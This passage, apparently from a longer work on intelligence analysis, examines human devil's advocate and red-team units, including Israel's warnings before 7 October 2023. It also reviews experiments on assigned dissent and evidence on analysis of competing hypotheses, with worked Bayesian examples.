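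It is also hard to name a decision that a Red Cell memo changed. Success would often go unnoticed, because a leader might read a memo, ask a better question the following week and forget what prompted it. Zenko's 2015 book is the fullest study of such units and draws on interviews with people who worked in or commissioned them. These interviewees know how the units operate but have reasons to think well of them.

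Zenko also describes a clear failure. Before the September 11 attacks, a red team at the Federal Aviation Administration secretly tested airport security and found weaknesses that terrorists could easily exploit, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' page on his book, *Red Team*. The administration's leaders ignored the findings. Zenko's first rule is that the boss must want the red team's work, and another is that the boss must be willing to hear bad news and act on it. These rules are sound, but the leaders who most need a dissenting unit are the least likely to follow them.

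### Israel's "opposite" office

Israel took the idea further than Washington did in the 1970s. Before the 1973 war, its military intelligence believed that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Israelis came to call this belief "the conception". After the Agranat Commission, the official inquiry into the failure, military intelligence set up a devil's advocate unit. Its nickname, Ipcha Mistabra, is an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud that means roughly "the opposite is more likely".

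Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the directorate's research division, described the unit in a 2007 paper for the Brookings Institution. The unit's officers criticised the analysts' work and wrote papers with contrary conclusions. They also wrote about sudden changes for the worse that nobody else expected. Their memos went straight to the head of military intelligence and all the main decision-makers, so no editor could suppress them. Kuperwasser said the officers were experienced and the analysts respected them, but he had helped to run the system.

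In September 2023 the unit's head used that access to warn about Hamas, the group that ruled Gaza. He described four warnings in a letter that Israel's Channel 12 later quoted, as reported in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. He circulated papers on 21 and 26 September, spoke at the intelligence branch's annual strategic assessment on the 26th, and repeated his case the next day at a weekly debate before the head of military intelligence.

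The army believed that Hamas wanted quiet. The officer argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority was showing signs of recovery. On 7 October Hamas and its allies broke through the border fence, killed more than 1,200 people and kidnapped 251.

According to its head, the unit did warn, in papers that went to "all decision-makers in the military and the political echelon". He wrote this in a letter on 3 December, when he had every reason to stress that he had been right, but he would have been foolish to invent papers that so many colleagues should have received. Delivery does not prove that anyone read the papers, and his letter does not show what the recipients thought.

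### Why the warnings changed nothing

The army's own inquiries suggest that the unit did little to challenge prevailing views. According to The Times of Israel's *Before Oct. 7, IDF probe shows, Hamas duped Israel*, findings released in February 2025 were that Israel's perceptions of Gaza were "rooted and deep" and that there had been "no meaningful attempts" to question them over the years. The Center for Israel Education lists a lack of critical internal review among the findings. The inquiries also concluded that the army needs a mechanism to examine and question its perceptions, although it had created such a mechanism half a century earlier.

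The officer's story and the inquiries' findings can both be true. All four warnings came between 16 and 10 days before the attack, while the belief they challenged had been hardening for years. The Jerusalem Post's sources in military intelligence said that people dismissed contrary information or reinterpreted it to fit the accepted view. A paper that arrived in late September would have been treated the same way.

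Accepting the officer's argument might not have saved the border communities either. He predicted a confrontation, but the army considered rockets the main threat from Gaza, so a general who fully agreed with him could have moved missile defences and left the fence as it was. The argument the officer described in his letter concerned Hamas's motives and did not address the army's belief that the fence and its surveillance would stop a large invasion.

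Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan for a large-scale attack and named it "Jericho Wall". In July 2022 Yaron Finkelman, then head of the army's operations division, ordered preparations for war based on the plan, but nobody acted on the order, according to Ynet. He also thought that Hamas could achieve surprise by disguising its preparations as a drill.

A sergeant in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, concluded from Hamas's training that it had practised the plan and could carry it out. Known publicly as V, the sergeant emailed this warning to senior intelligence officers in the last days before the attack. Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, quote a lieutenant colonel's reply to V's warnings: "It sounds imaginary to me." Swan (2026) reports in *IDF dismisses Gaza Division intelligence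 officer over October 7 failures* that the army dismissed the division's intelligence officer in September 2026. He had allegedly called detailed warnings "completely imaginary".

The devil's advocate had direct access to senior leaders but apparently gave them a more general argument than V, who had better evidence and no such access, could have made. A unit of this kind could have helped a great deal by finding V and showing the training reports to the chief of staff.

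Hanauer and Connell, who studied the failure for an American defence research institute, mainly blame leaders who would not consider that their view of Hamas might be wrong. They also found few processes that could credibly challenge established assumptions, and a rigid hierarchy that stifled dissent, especially from female analysts and border sentries. Lappin (2025), in *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*, reports that a later review of the army's inquiries, led by the retired general Sami Turgeman, found that the available intelligence should have led to an alert.

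Bar (2024) recalls in *7 October* that, as the fiftieth anniversary of the 1973 war approached, the Israeli media were full of discussion about whether an intelligence failure like the one in 1973 could recur. Two weeks before the 7 October attack, the commander of Unit 8200 warned the unit in a letter that it could. Evidently, people can agree that they might hold a false belief without suspecting any particular belief.

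The inquiries have their own bias. Military intelligence investigated itself and, according to Ynet's *Examining the failures of Israel's intelligence on October 7*, did so with the same mindset that had failed. An army is more comfortable reporting that it lacked a mechanism for dissent than that its leaders ignored the one they had. The first inquiries also left out the handling of intelligence about Hamas's attack plans since 2018. The chief of staff later appointed a panel to investigate that, according to The Times of Israel's *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF's handling of intel*.

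### Experiments on assigned dissent

In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), psychologist Charlan Nemeth of the University of California, Berkeley, describes two of her experiments on whether people take a devil's advocate seriously.

In the first, participants in groups of four discussed a personal injury case by computer and chose the victim's compensation from eight options, rising in steps of $75,000. Everyone started below $150,000. The experimenters had written in advance the messages that appeared to come from the other three people. In one version, all three agreed with the participant. In another, one of them sincerely favoured a high award. In a third, that person made the same arguments after the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

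Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter produced more ideas of their own and considered both sides. The group with the devil's advocate produced more thoughts supporting their original position, and the exercise had apparently helped them convince themselves that they were right.

In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) then tried to make the technique more effective. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and in every group with a dissenter, an accomplice of the experimenters typed the same scripted objections. The accomplice posed as a sincere dissenter in some groups and as a devil's advocate in others. The devil's advocate's real view was either unknown to the group, known to be the opposite of the script, or known to match it.

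Participants who heard the sincere dissenter later proposed more and better solutions. None of the three devil's advocates had a significant effect. Being asked to disagree removed the benefit even when everyone knew the advocate believed the arguments.

This last condition is uncomfortably close to the Israeli case. The unit's head seems to have meant what he wrote, but his job was to write dissents. Nemeth suggests that listeners respond to a dissenter's courage and conviction, which a role-player does not show. Listeners also know that they cannot persuade someone who is playing a part, so they have less reason to engage. A reader can treat answering a devil's advocate as part of the exercise too, by thinking of a few good replies and feeling that the alternative has been considered.

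Other experiments have produced more favorable results for the technique, partly because they compare it with no challenge at all. In a 1990 meta-analysis, Charles Schwenk statistically combined the results of experiments in which some people received only an expert's recommendation and others also received a devil's advocate's critique of it. The critique improved decisions on average. Schwenk also examined dialectical inquiry, in which the critic adds a counter-proposal based on different assumptions. Its results were less consistent, and he did not find it clearly better than the critique alone.

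A small comparison of the two methods had a similar result. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave a planning task to 25 groups. Those using devil's advocacy stated better assumptions than those using dialectical inquiry, but took longer to finish. *Uncovering hidden profiles* describes an experiment in which the members of each team held different pieces of the information they needed. Teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams that simply talked, but their members disliked one another more, which could make a good decision harder to carry out.

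Most of these studies involve short tasks with no consequences, but *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) used people with relevant experience. Its 201 participants were employees and managers who worked in groups of three. Some groups agreed at the start and some did not, and half of each kind used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking only for information that supported their favourite option.

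Real disagreement and a devil's advocate can also work together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) found that groups with both became less likely to keep investing in a failing course. Sincere dissent can help even when the dissenter is wrong. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 groups a problem that they could solve only by pooling what each member knew. Groups that began in agreement on a wrong answer hardly ever solved it, while those that began divided did significantly better, even when every member started with a wrong answer. This was mainly because the divided groups discussed the problem more intensively.

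An agency with a sincere dissenter should therefore promote that person's argument before it assigns anyone to invent one. If everyone honestly agrees, a devil's advocate is probably better than nothing, because a written critique can still raise an option nobody had considered. Nemeth herself told Behavioral Scientist, in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that days of serious written work on a counter-argument come close to sincere dissent. An officer in a permanent unit has time for that work, unlike a colleague whom the chairman picks at the start of a meeting.

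But the laboratory participants had no careers at stake and had held their opinions for less than an hour. V was a sincere dissenter with excellent evidence, and a senior officer still called the warning imaginary. Sincerity seems to make people think harder when they are willing to listen, so it is of little help to a sergeant whose superiors can ignore the warning.

### Keeping the unit useful

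Whoever sets up a permanent unit has to decide how long members serve. After ten years, everyone can predict a member's objections, while six months is barely enough time to learn which assumptions are worth challenging. The three years that the former Red Cell member served seem about right, particularly if terms overlap so that someone always remembers what the unit said before.

After leaving the unit, most members will return to managers whose work they have criticised, and those managers should not control their next posting or promotion. It helps if the agency sends people to the unit whom analysts already admire. If managers use it to get rid of difficult colleagues, readers will soon notice and discount its papers.

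A dissenting unit needs direct access to senior readers, since the people whose judgement is in question would otherwise decide whether its criticism gets through. Israel's experience suggests that a reply should also be required. If the head of research had been required to answer the September papers in writing and list the signs that would show Hamas was preparing to attack, someone might have had to look for V's evidence. A reply would not have guaranteed a better decision.

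How often the unit warns affects how much the president can learn from each warning. Suppose the president thinks there is a 5% chance that Northland's autumn exercise conceals an attack. If the unit warns of an attack every autumn because that is its job, its warning should leave the estimate at 5%. If it would instead warn in 80% of the years with an attack and only 10% of the others, its warning should raise the estimate to (0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1), or about 30%.

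A devil's advocate who must always dissent will write a dissenting paper whether or not the evidence supports one. The president can therefore learn from what the paper reports, such as an unexplained field hospital, but not from the fact that it was written. A unit can make its dissent more informative by stating how strongly its members believe each argument, and by keeping a separate, rarely used label for warnings that they mean.

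Several signs suggest that a unit has become a ritual:

- Readers can guess what a paper will conclude from its subject.
- The unit writes about distant or exotic possibilities and leaves alone the judgements on which current policy depends.
- Analysts never reply to its papers, and nobody can name a judgement, a collection request or a plan that changed because of one.
- Leaders mention the unit when asked whether they considered alternatives, but cannot say what it told them.

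A leader can check the third sign in an afternoon by asking the analysts what they did in response to each of the unit's last ten papers. Even a good unit won't win every argument unless the analysts are bad enough to need replacing. But if the analysts did nothing about any of the ten papers, the unit is providing only the appearance of dissent.

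## Structuring the analysts' own reasoning: competing hypotheses and related techniques

Rival teams and dissenting units challenge other analysts' assessments. Agencies also try to make analysts challenge their own reasoning by using structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step written procedures meant to expose assumptions and alternatives. These cost much less than a second team. American and British agencies taught them widely before anyone had done much to test whether they work, and the results since then have mostly been disappointing.

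### What Congress asked for in 2004

The September 11 attacks and the error over Iraq's weapons led Congress to pass the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*. Section 1017 gave the new director of national intelligence 180 days to set up a process for "alternative analysis" and to make a person or body responsible for ensuring that agencies challenge the information and conclusions in their own products "as appropriate". The Act notes that this is commonly called "red-team analysis". Under section 1019, officials who review finished intelligence should check whether it includes alternative analyses where appropriate.

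Congress had good reason to make this a legal duty. The agencies already had devil's advocates and red teams, but nobody had used them to challenge the assessments of Iraq's weapons. The Act at least makes somebody answerable for failing to use them.

Section 1017 of the Act names no technique, and an agency could comply by commissioning a rival team. People often describe the Act as more specific than this. Stephen Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, says it requires analysts to use structured techniques. The agencies chose to rely heavily on techniques. By March 2008, the basic ones formed the core of the Defense Intelligence Agency's foundation courses for analysts, according to the agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008).

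### The Tradecraft Primer

The DIA wrote its primer as a companion to the main American handbook, CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, whose best-known edition dates from 2009. The main handbook is meant to help analysts cope with complex events, incomplete and ambiguous information, and "the inherent limitations of the human mind". It presents twelve techniques in three groups:

| Group | Purpose | Examples |
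|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | Make assumptions and arguments easier to see | Key assumptions check, analysis of competing hypotheses, indicators of change |
| Contrarian | Challenge the current view | Devil's advocacy, Team A/Team B, "what if?" analysis |
| Imaginative | Produce new ideas and possible futures | Brainstorming, alternative futures |

The key assumptions check is one of the simplest techniques. Analysts list everything that must be true for their main judgement to hold, then ask how sure they are of each item and what would follow if it were false. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a study for the RAND research institute by Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016), describes a CIA paper that used this technique. The analysts identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgement and set out the evidence for and against each,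 the gaps in what they knew, and any sign that the assumption had once been true but no longer was. An appendix gave their confidence in each assumption, including dissenting views, and how much the conclusion depended on it.

In the Northland case, the analyst relies on the lack of orders for extra ammunition to judge that the army is only on exercise. This assumes that Northland would need more ammunition to attack and would order it in a way that intercepts could reveal. If Northland filled its border depots last spring, the lack of orders means very little.

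The method's weakness is that people have to notice an assumption before they can list it. An Israeli analyst in 2023 might have written down "Hamas wants quiet" and never thought to add "the fence will hold".

### The eight steps of ACH

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is the best-known diagnostic technique. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, set it out in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his 1999 book on the psychology of intelligence analysis. An analyst following the version now taught would:

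1. List all the plausible hypotheses, which should exclude one another.
2. List the significant evidence, including evidence that is missing.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence. Working along one row at a time, rate how consistent the item is with each hypothesis, from 2 (highly consistent) to −2 (highly inconsistent).
4. Remove evidence that does not help to tell the hypotheses apart.
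5. Add up only the negative ratings in each column. The hypothesis with the least against it ranks first.
6. Check whether the ranking would change if a few critical items were wrong or meant something else.
7. Report the conclusions, including how likely the alternatives are.
8. Name future events that would show the conclusion to be right or wrong.

Heuer chose this order because he thought that analysts tend to settle on a favourite explanation and then collect evidence that fits it, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Much of that evidence fits other explanations equally well. Northland's two brigades near the border are as consistent with the autumn exercise as with an attack, so they should drop out at step 4. An analyst who considers one hypothesis at a time can easily miss this, but working along the rows forces the analyst to compare the hypotheses.

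Step 5 is more controversial. Heuer wanted analysts to try to disprove hypotheses, as the philosopher Karl Popper said scientists should. Popper was mainly concerned with universal laws, such as "all swans are white", which one black swan disproves but no number of white swans can prove. Most intelligence hypotheses concern a single case, such as "Northland is about to attack", and evidence against them usually makes them less likely without ruling them out.

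### When the scoring rule gets it backwards

Suppose an analyst has two hypotheses, A and B, and five items of evidence. The analyst would need the first three columns of figures below to use ACH and to calculate probabilities.

| Evidence | Rating for A | Rating for B | Likelihood under A compared with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 2 | 0 | Twice as likely |
| Item 2 | 2 | 0 | Twice as likely |
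| Item 3 | 2 | 1 | Twice as likely |
| Item 4 | 2 | 0 | Twice as likely |
| Item 5 | −2 | −1 | Half as likely |
| **Result** | **−2** | **−1** | **8 to 1 for A** |

Under ACH the analyst ignores every positive rating. Hypothesis A scores −2 and hypothesis B scores −1, so B ranks first, even though four of the five items fit A very well and hardly bear on B.

Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability, gives the opposite answer. The analyst starts with the odds before seeing the evidence and, for each item, multiplies them by the item's probability under A divided by its probability under B. With equal starting odds, the result is 1 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × ½ = 8, or odds of 8 to 1 for A, which is a probability of about 89%.

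Each method depends on assumptions that an analyst might get wrong. ACH gives no weight to supporting evidence, even when it stays in the matrix, and ignores how likely each hypothesis was at the start. It also treats one rating of −2 as equal to two ratings of −1, although nobody has defined what those numbers measure. Bayes' rule requires the analyst to estimate the likelihoods, and A and B must be the only possibilities. Multiplying the figures also assumes that the items are independent once we know which hypothesis is true. If the first four items all came from one informant, they might together contribute only a single factor of 2, and the odds would then be 2 × ½, or even. Readers of the daily briefs on Iraq could easily have made the same mistake of treating related reports as independent evidence.

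ACH would give the right answer if item 5 were a hundred times less likely under A than under B, because the odds would then be 16 to 100, or about 6 to 1 for B. Heuer's rule works when a piece of evidence comes close to ruling out a hypothesis, because several mildly favourable facts should not outweigh it. But an analyst whose lowest rating is −2 cannot record the difference between "somewhat unlikely" and "almost impossible".

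Because the scale is vague, analysts can also agree about the evidence and still reach different conclusions. Suppose three analysts agree that five items count weakly against A and that three items count more strongly against B. Each rates the five items against A at −1, for a total of −5. The first analyst rates all three items against B at −2, for a total of −6, and ranks A first. The second uses −2 twice and −1 once, which makes a tie. The third reserves −2 for extreme cases, rates all three items at −1, for a total of −3, and ranks B first.

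Britain's Ministry of Defence has taught a different method under the name ACH. As Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) point out in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, analysts following the ministry's handbook judge how likely the evidence would be if each hypothesis were true, then add up those scores. This method at least counts evidence in favour of a hypothesis. A leader who hears that analysts "used ACH" needs to ask which version they used.

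### Early experiments

Agencies had little evidence that these methods worked when they adopted them. One study of structured hypothesis testing, published by the Joint Military Intelligence College in 2000, included two controlled experiments with analysts at American military commands. Artner and colleagues report that the method markedly improved accuracy in one experiment and had little effect in the other.

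Lehner and colleagues (2008) tested ACH on 24 people, some of whom had experience as analysts. According to Dhami and colleagues, the evidence arrived in stages, and later evidence began to support a hypothesis that the early evidence had contradicted. The experimenters measured confirmation bias by checking whether people who were confident in their initial hypothesis also tended to think that new evidence supported it. ACH reduced this bias among people without analytic experience but made no difference among those with experience, partly because they had shown less bias to begin with. It did not seem to make people more willing to switch hypotheses. The results are only suggestive because the study had so few participants and some people in the comparison group already knew ACH.

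Two other small experiments are no more decisive. In one, nine groups of three students all used a collaborative version of ACH. Confirmation bias appeared in every group and was stronger where the members started with similar beliefs. In the other, with 27 junior engineers, those using ACH did not consistently do better than those using one of two other techniques, but neither of these was mainly meant for testing hypotheses.

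### Fifty analysts and four tribes

In the most informative experiment, Dhami and colleagues studied 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, most of them fairly new to the job. The researchers randomly assigned half to take a half-day ACH course and then use the method on a task. The others did the same task however they liked and took the course afterwards.

The task concerned an imaginary region where four tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. The government had captured a randomly chosen inhabitant, and the analysts had to judge which tribe he came from. They had 12 clues, such as his age, his languages and whether he had a job, and they knew how common each characteristic was in each tribe. The story included a truth serum, so they did not have to worry about lies. If we treat the clues as independent, Bayes' rule gives probabilities of 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%,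 so the best answer was the third tribe, the Conda.

| Measure | Using ACH | Not using ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the Conda | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Average error in each tribe's probability | 26 percentage points | 21 percentage points |
| Sum of the four probabilities, which should be 100% | 177% | 154% |
| Took account of the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Correlation between a clue's rated and true usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |
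| Checked whether different assumptions would change the answer | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |

Neither group did well. About a third of the analysts in each chose the right tribe, compared with the quarter expected from guessing. Random numbers would have produced an average error of 33 points.

The ACH group's probabilities were somewhat worse, but with 25 people in each group the difference could easily be due to chance, so it is fairer to conclude that ACH did not help than that it did harm. The figures on population shares are more reliable, and they are easy to explain because ACH has no step in which the analyst considers how common each tribe is.

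ACH helped analysts recognise much better which clues were useful, but how well they did this had almost no connection with how accurate their probabilities were. Among the analysts working without ACH, those who judged the clues better also gave more accurate probabilities. A plausible explanation is that the ACH group did the useful work in steps 3 and 4, then lost most of the benefit in step 5 by reducing it to a few crude scores. Twenty of the 25 analysts in that group had at least two tribes tied.

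Most of the 25 analysts trained in ACH did not follow its scoring rule. Only five relied solely on inconsistent evidence, as they had just learned to do, while 19 counted both consistent and inconsistent evidence. Counting both is the better method, but the experiment therefore tested ACH as newly trained analysts use it, which may differ from what Heuer intended.

### Correcting and averaging the answers

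The researchers also tried two ways of improving the analysts' probabilities after the analysts had finished. Both worked better than ACH, and neither required any training.

One was recalibration, which here means adjusting a set of probabilities so that they add up to 100%. Suppose an analyst gives the four tribes 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, a total of 120%. The smallest overall change that fixes this takes 5 points off each, leaving 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. Across all 50 analysts, this method cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Dividing each probability by the total instead did slightly better, cutting the error to 13 points. Recalibration also removed nearly all of the difference between the ACH group and the others.

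The other method was averaging. When the researchers recalibrated all 50 sets of answers and then averaged them, the error fell to 9 points, 61% lower than at the start. Most of the gain came from the first three analysts. Giving more weight to analysts whose original answers were more coherent did not help.

These gains are real, but some simple comparisons make them less impressive. Anyone who answered 25% for every tribe would have been off by 13.5 points on average, which is better than the typical analyst even after the main form of recalibration. Someone who ignored all 12 clues and copied out the tribes' shares of the population would have been off by only 9.5 points, about as good as the combined judgement of 50 trained people. (That person would, however, have picked the wrong tribe as the most likely.)

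Averaging also reduces error partly by pulling extreme answers towards the middle. When the researchers averaged random numbers, the error fell by a similar amount. The ranking of the four tribes is better evidence for averaging, because larger groups of analysts came closer to the right order, while averaging random numbers did not improve it. The analysts did know something about the answer, but each knew so little that it was hard to detect in individual responses.

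An agency could easily ask three analysts for separate probabilities and average them. The analysts must write their numbers down before they talk to each other, and the hypotheses must be clear enough to assign probabilities to. Averaging won't help if all three share a false assumption, as most analysts of Iraq's weapons did.

### Is the test fair?

Defenders of ACH can object that no real case resembles the tribes problem, because analysts seldom know all the possible answers and nobody gives them exact percentages. Dhami and colleagues reply that real problems are harder, so a method that fails on an easy problem is unlikely to work on them.

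That reply is only partly convincing. ACH is supposed to make analysts think of explanations they would otherwise overlook, but these analysts received all four hypotheses with the task, which left little room for this benefit. ACH is also supposed to work best in a small team whose members challenge one another's ratings, and these analysts worked alone. The reply is much more convincing about the scoring rule. If adding up the negatives gives poor results when the evidence is complete and honest, it is hard to see why it would do better when the evidence is incomplete and possibly planted.

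In another experiment, with a task closer to real investigation, 191 law students read about a criminal suspect and chose what further evidence to collect. Some learned ACH, while others only read about cognitive bias. Both groups preferred questions that could clear the suspect, and they did not differ in how likely they thought he was to be guilty. Only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the matrix.

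### Do analysts have the bias that ACH is meant to cure?

Research published in 2024 examined the matrix and the bias it is meant to reduce. In one experiment, 161 staff and students at a British university judged two hypotheses on 12 items of evidence. Some saw the usual ACH matrix, with the hypotheses in columns, while others saw the same matrix turned on its side or ordinary paragraphs. The researchers designed the evidence so that people who looked only at supporting items would choose one hypothesis, and people who gave weight to contrary items would choose the other.

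People who saw the hypotheses in rows were the least likely to rely on supporting evidence alone. The ACH layout had no clear advantage over plain text. The researchers think reading across a line makes it easier to follow all the evidence on one hypothesis. That makes sense, though it goes against Heuer's reason for working through one item of evidence at a time. Most of the participants were students aged about 20, so it would be worth repeating the experiment with analysts before redesigning any forms.

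The second experiment involved 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets. Two-thirds of them weighed the evidence on both sides without being told to, while 19% relied on supporting evidence alone and 15% relied on contrary evidence alone, as ACH requires. When the researchers changed how credible the sources were, 98% of those who weighed both sides changed their answer, compared with 73% of those who looked only at supporting evidence and 33% of those who looked only at contrary evidence. The last group had only about nine people, so its exact figure means little, but ACH would still require most of these participants to give up a balanced approach, which is a strange way to reduce bias.

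These results do not show that analysts are free of confirmation bias in their jobs. The Dutch participants had no stake in the answer and had not spent ten years defending one of the hypotheses. Analysts of Iraq's weapons had a long history with the subject, which a 12-item exercise would not reproduce.

### Why reviewers disagree

Coulthart reached a much more favourable conclusion than most later researchers. He evaluated 12 core techniques using a random sample from more than 2,000 studies, and found moderate to strong evidence for three of them: ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. A later review covered only experiments on ACH, of which it found six. It concluded that ACH as a whole has little or no benefit for the quality of judgement and may reduce it, and advised agencies to stop requiring analysts to learn or use the method. One of its two authors had helped to run the British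 experiment, so the review is not a fully independent check on that work. Another review supported brainstorming and devil's advocacy but found no empirical support for ACH.

Reviewers disagree partly because the larger trials came after Coulthart's work. They have also used different measures of success. A technique can reduce a sign of bias, as Lehner and colleagues found with inexperienced people, without making answers more accurate. "ACH" also covers several activities. A reviewer who finds that listing alternatives or weighing evidence helps may count that in favour of ACH, while a reviewer who tests the whole procedure also tests the scoring rule.

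Coulthart also found that weighting evidence appears to matter more than looking for evidence that disproves a hypothesis, and an experiment with 21 graduate students supported this. So even the favourable review gives little support to the step that most distinguishes ACH from ordinary careful thought.

He also found that face-to-face collaboration reduces creativity, which suggests that people should write down their ideas alone before a brainstorming session. His survey of 80 analysts at one American agency found that one in three never used structured techniques. Analysts with more training, and those who thought the techniques valuable, were more likely to use them. Time pressure made no clear difference, which is surprising because nearly everyone Artner and colleagues interviewed mentioned analysts who found the techniques too slow. Analysts may find it easier to tell a researcher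 that they are too busy to use a technique than that they think it is useless.

### What the techniques do to finished papers

Artner and colleagues approached the question from the other end, by reading what the agencies had actually produced.

| Sample | Papers | Showed use of a structured technique |
|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments, two weeks in July 2014 | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council products, July 2014 | 14 | 4 |
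| CIA and DIA papers on four subjects, 2013 | 20 | 8 |

The reviewers thought that the 18 papers that used a technique generally considered a broader range of outcomes. Most of the others gave a single forecast in which present trends continued. One council memo relied on a crucial assumption that the reviewers found doubtful, and they thought an assumptions check would have improved the memo.

This result is mildly encouraging, but much of it follows from the choice of technique. More than half of the 18 papers used alternative scenarios, and a paper built on several scenarios is bound to discuss several outcomes. The reviewers did not check whether any forecasts came true. They also could not tell whether the technique had broadened the analysts' thinking or whether broad-minded analysts had chosen the technique. They presented the work as a pilot and proposed a much larger study, but the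 intelligence agencies did not fund one.

### Can a reviewer see the reasoning?

Many defenders of the techniques base their case on transparency rather than accuracy. They argue that a structured analysis lets a manager or reader see how the analyst reached a conclusion, and therefore where the reasoning might have gone wrong. Heuer's chapter recommends ACH for controversial issues partly because it leaves "an audit trail". This argument is serious because a leader who cannot check the evidence might still be able to check the reasoning.

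The argument depends on the matrix accurately recording how the analyst decided. The British experiment provides a test, because Dhami and colleagues compared each analyst's conclusion with the analyst's own working. In the ACH group, 16 of the 25 analysts reached the conclusion their matrix supported, and the other nine reached a different one. Only one of the 25 applied the rating scale consistently from one item of evidence to the next. These matrices would therefore often have failed to show a reviewer why the analyst reached that conclusion.

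Among the analysts without ACH, 16 reached conclusions that matched their working, and the other nine left too little working for the researchers to check. Each group therefore had 16 analysts whose reasoning was verifiably consistent, even though the match rate among checkable cases was lower with ACH. A reviewer could have spotted the nine mismatches in the ACH group and asked about them, but the nine analysts who couldn't be checked had left too little working to question.

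A weaker version of the defence therefore holds. A matrix is poor evidence of how an analyst thought, but it gives a reviewer a specific claim to challenge. The reviewer can ask, for example, why the conclusion depends on the field hospital when the analyst rated it as neutral. This helps only if someone checks the matrix. An unchecked matrix may even be harmful, because it makes a weak judgement look rigorous.

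Readers outside the agency can seldom check the analysts' reasoning. None of the 18 papers in the RAND sample included an ACH matrix or mentioned using one. Most of the papers with scenarios did not explain how the scenarios were developed, so a reader could not tell whether they came from a careful procedure or one analyst's intuition.

The claim that structure helps reviewers is plausible but unproven, because the experiments have also not tested it. Researchers could easily do so by planting the same error in two versions of an assessment, one with a matrix and one in ordinary prose, and counting how many reviewers found it in each.

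### Using the parts that help

The evidence supports keeping some steps of ACH: listing the alternatives, asking which evidence distinguishes between them, and checking what would change the answer. It doesn't support adding up the negative ratings. Instead, an analyst could write down how likely each hypothesis was before the new evidence arrived, then estimate how much more likely each important item of evidence is under one hypothesis than another.

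For Northland, suppose the analyst again begins with a 5% chance of a hidden attack, or odds of 1 to 19. If a field hospital is four times as likely to appear before an attack as during an ordinary exercise, the odds become 4 to 19, or about 17%. If the lack of ammunition orders is only a third as likely before an attack as during an exercise, the odds fall to 4 to 57, or about 7%. All of these inputs are guesses, but a reviewer can dispute each one separately and can see that the answer depends heavily on the ammunition, which adding up minus signs would not show.

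Some cheaper methods have better experimental support than ACH. Dhami and colleagues describe research in which people were less inclined to dismiss unwelcome evidence after imagining how they would have reacted if the same evidence had pointed the other way. In another study, one session of a video game that measured players' biases and gave them feedback reduced those biases for at least two months. Neither study shows that intelligence assessments would become more accurate, so an agency should try these methods on a small scale and measure the results before training everyone.

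A leader can use the first of these methods without training. When an analyst dismisses the field hospital as routine, the president can ask what the analyst would have said if there had been no hospital. If the analyst would have found its absence reassuring, its presence should be at least slightly worrying.

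## Putting disagreement before the leader and keeping score

Suppose the analysts of Northland have listed their assumptions, weighed the field hospital sensibly and still disagree. Most agencies put the chance of an attack this month at 10%, but one puts it at 40%. The president needs to learn of this dispute, understand what it is about and decide whom to believe.

### Four ways to present a dissent

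| Format | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Footnote or short dissent | It takes seconds to read and names who disagrees | Readers skip it, and the majority still sets the question |
| Parallel text | Both sides answer the same question in equal space | One eccentric can look like half of the experts |
| Separate paper | The dissenters can choose their own question and argue at length | Readers may never compare it with the main report |
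| Oral debate | The leader can ask questions | Rank and fluency count for too much, and little stays on record |

Several of these risks have already occurred. The State Department's doubts about African uranium were on page 84 of the Iraq estimate, the separate papers from Israel's devil's advocate apparently had no effect, and the CIA's junior specialists lost a debate to Team B.

For a written dispute about a single question, parallel text is probably the best choice, especially if both sides must say what would change their minds:

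| | Most agencies | Dissenting agency |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack this month | 10% | 40% |
| The field hospital | This year's exercise is larger | The army expects casualties |
| No orders for extra ammunition | The army is not ready to fight | The border depots may already be full |
| What would change our minds | Full depots | Half-empty depots |

The president can now see that the dispute depends largely on the depots, and can ask for photographs of them. A footnote recording that one agency "assesses a higher likelihood of attack" would not have shown this.

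### George's "multiple advocacy"

Alexander George, an American political scientist, thought that presidents should organise arguments among their officials instead of suppressing them. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, George (1972) gave the president three jobs: to make sure somebody argues for each interesting option, to help advocates who lack the resources to argue well, and to correct faults in the process before they affect the decision.

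The second job is the hardest. George's notes list access to the president as a resource, along with responsibility for carrying out the policy and powerful allies in Congress or the press. A task force therefore needs people with enough influence and skill to argue, and one representative from each agency may not be enough. It also needs time, and George acknowledged that a crisis strains multiple advocacy just when a president most needs it.

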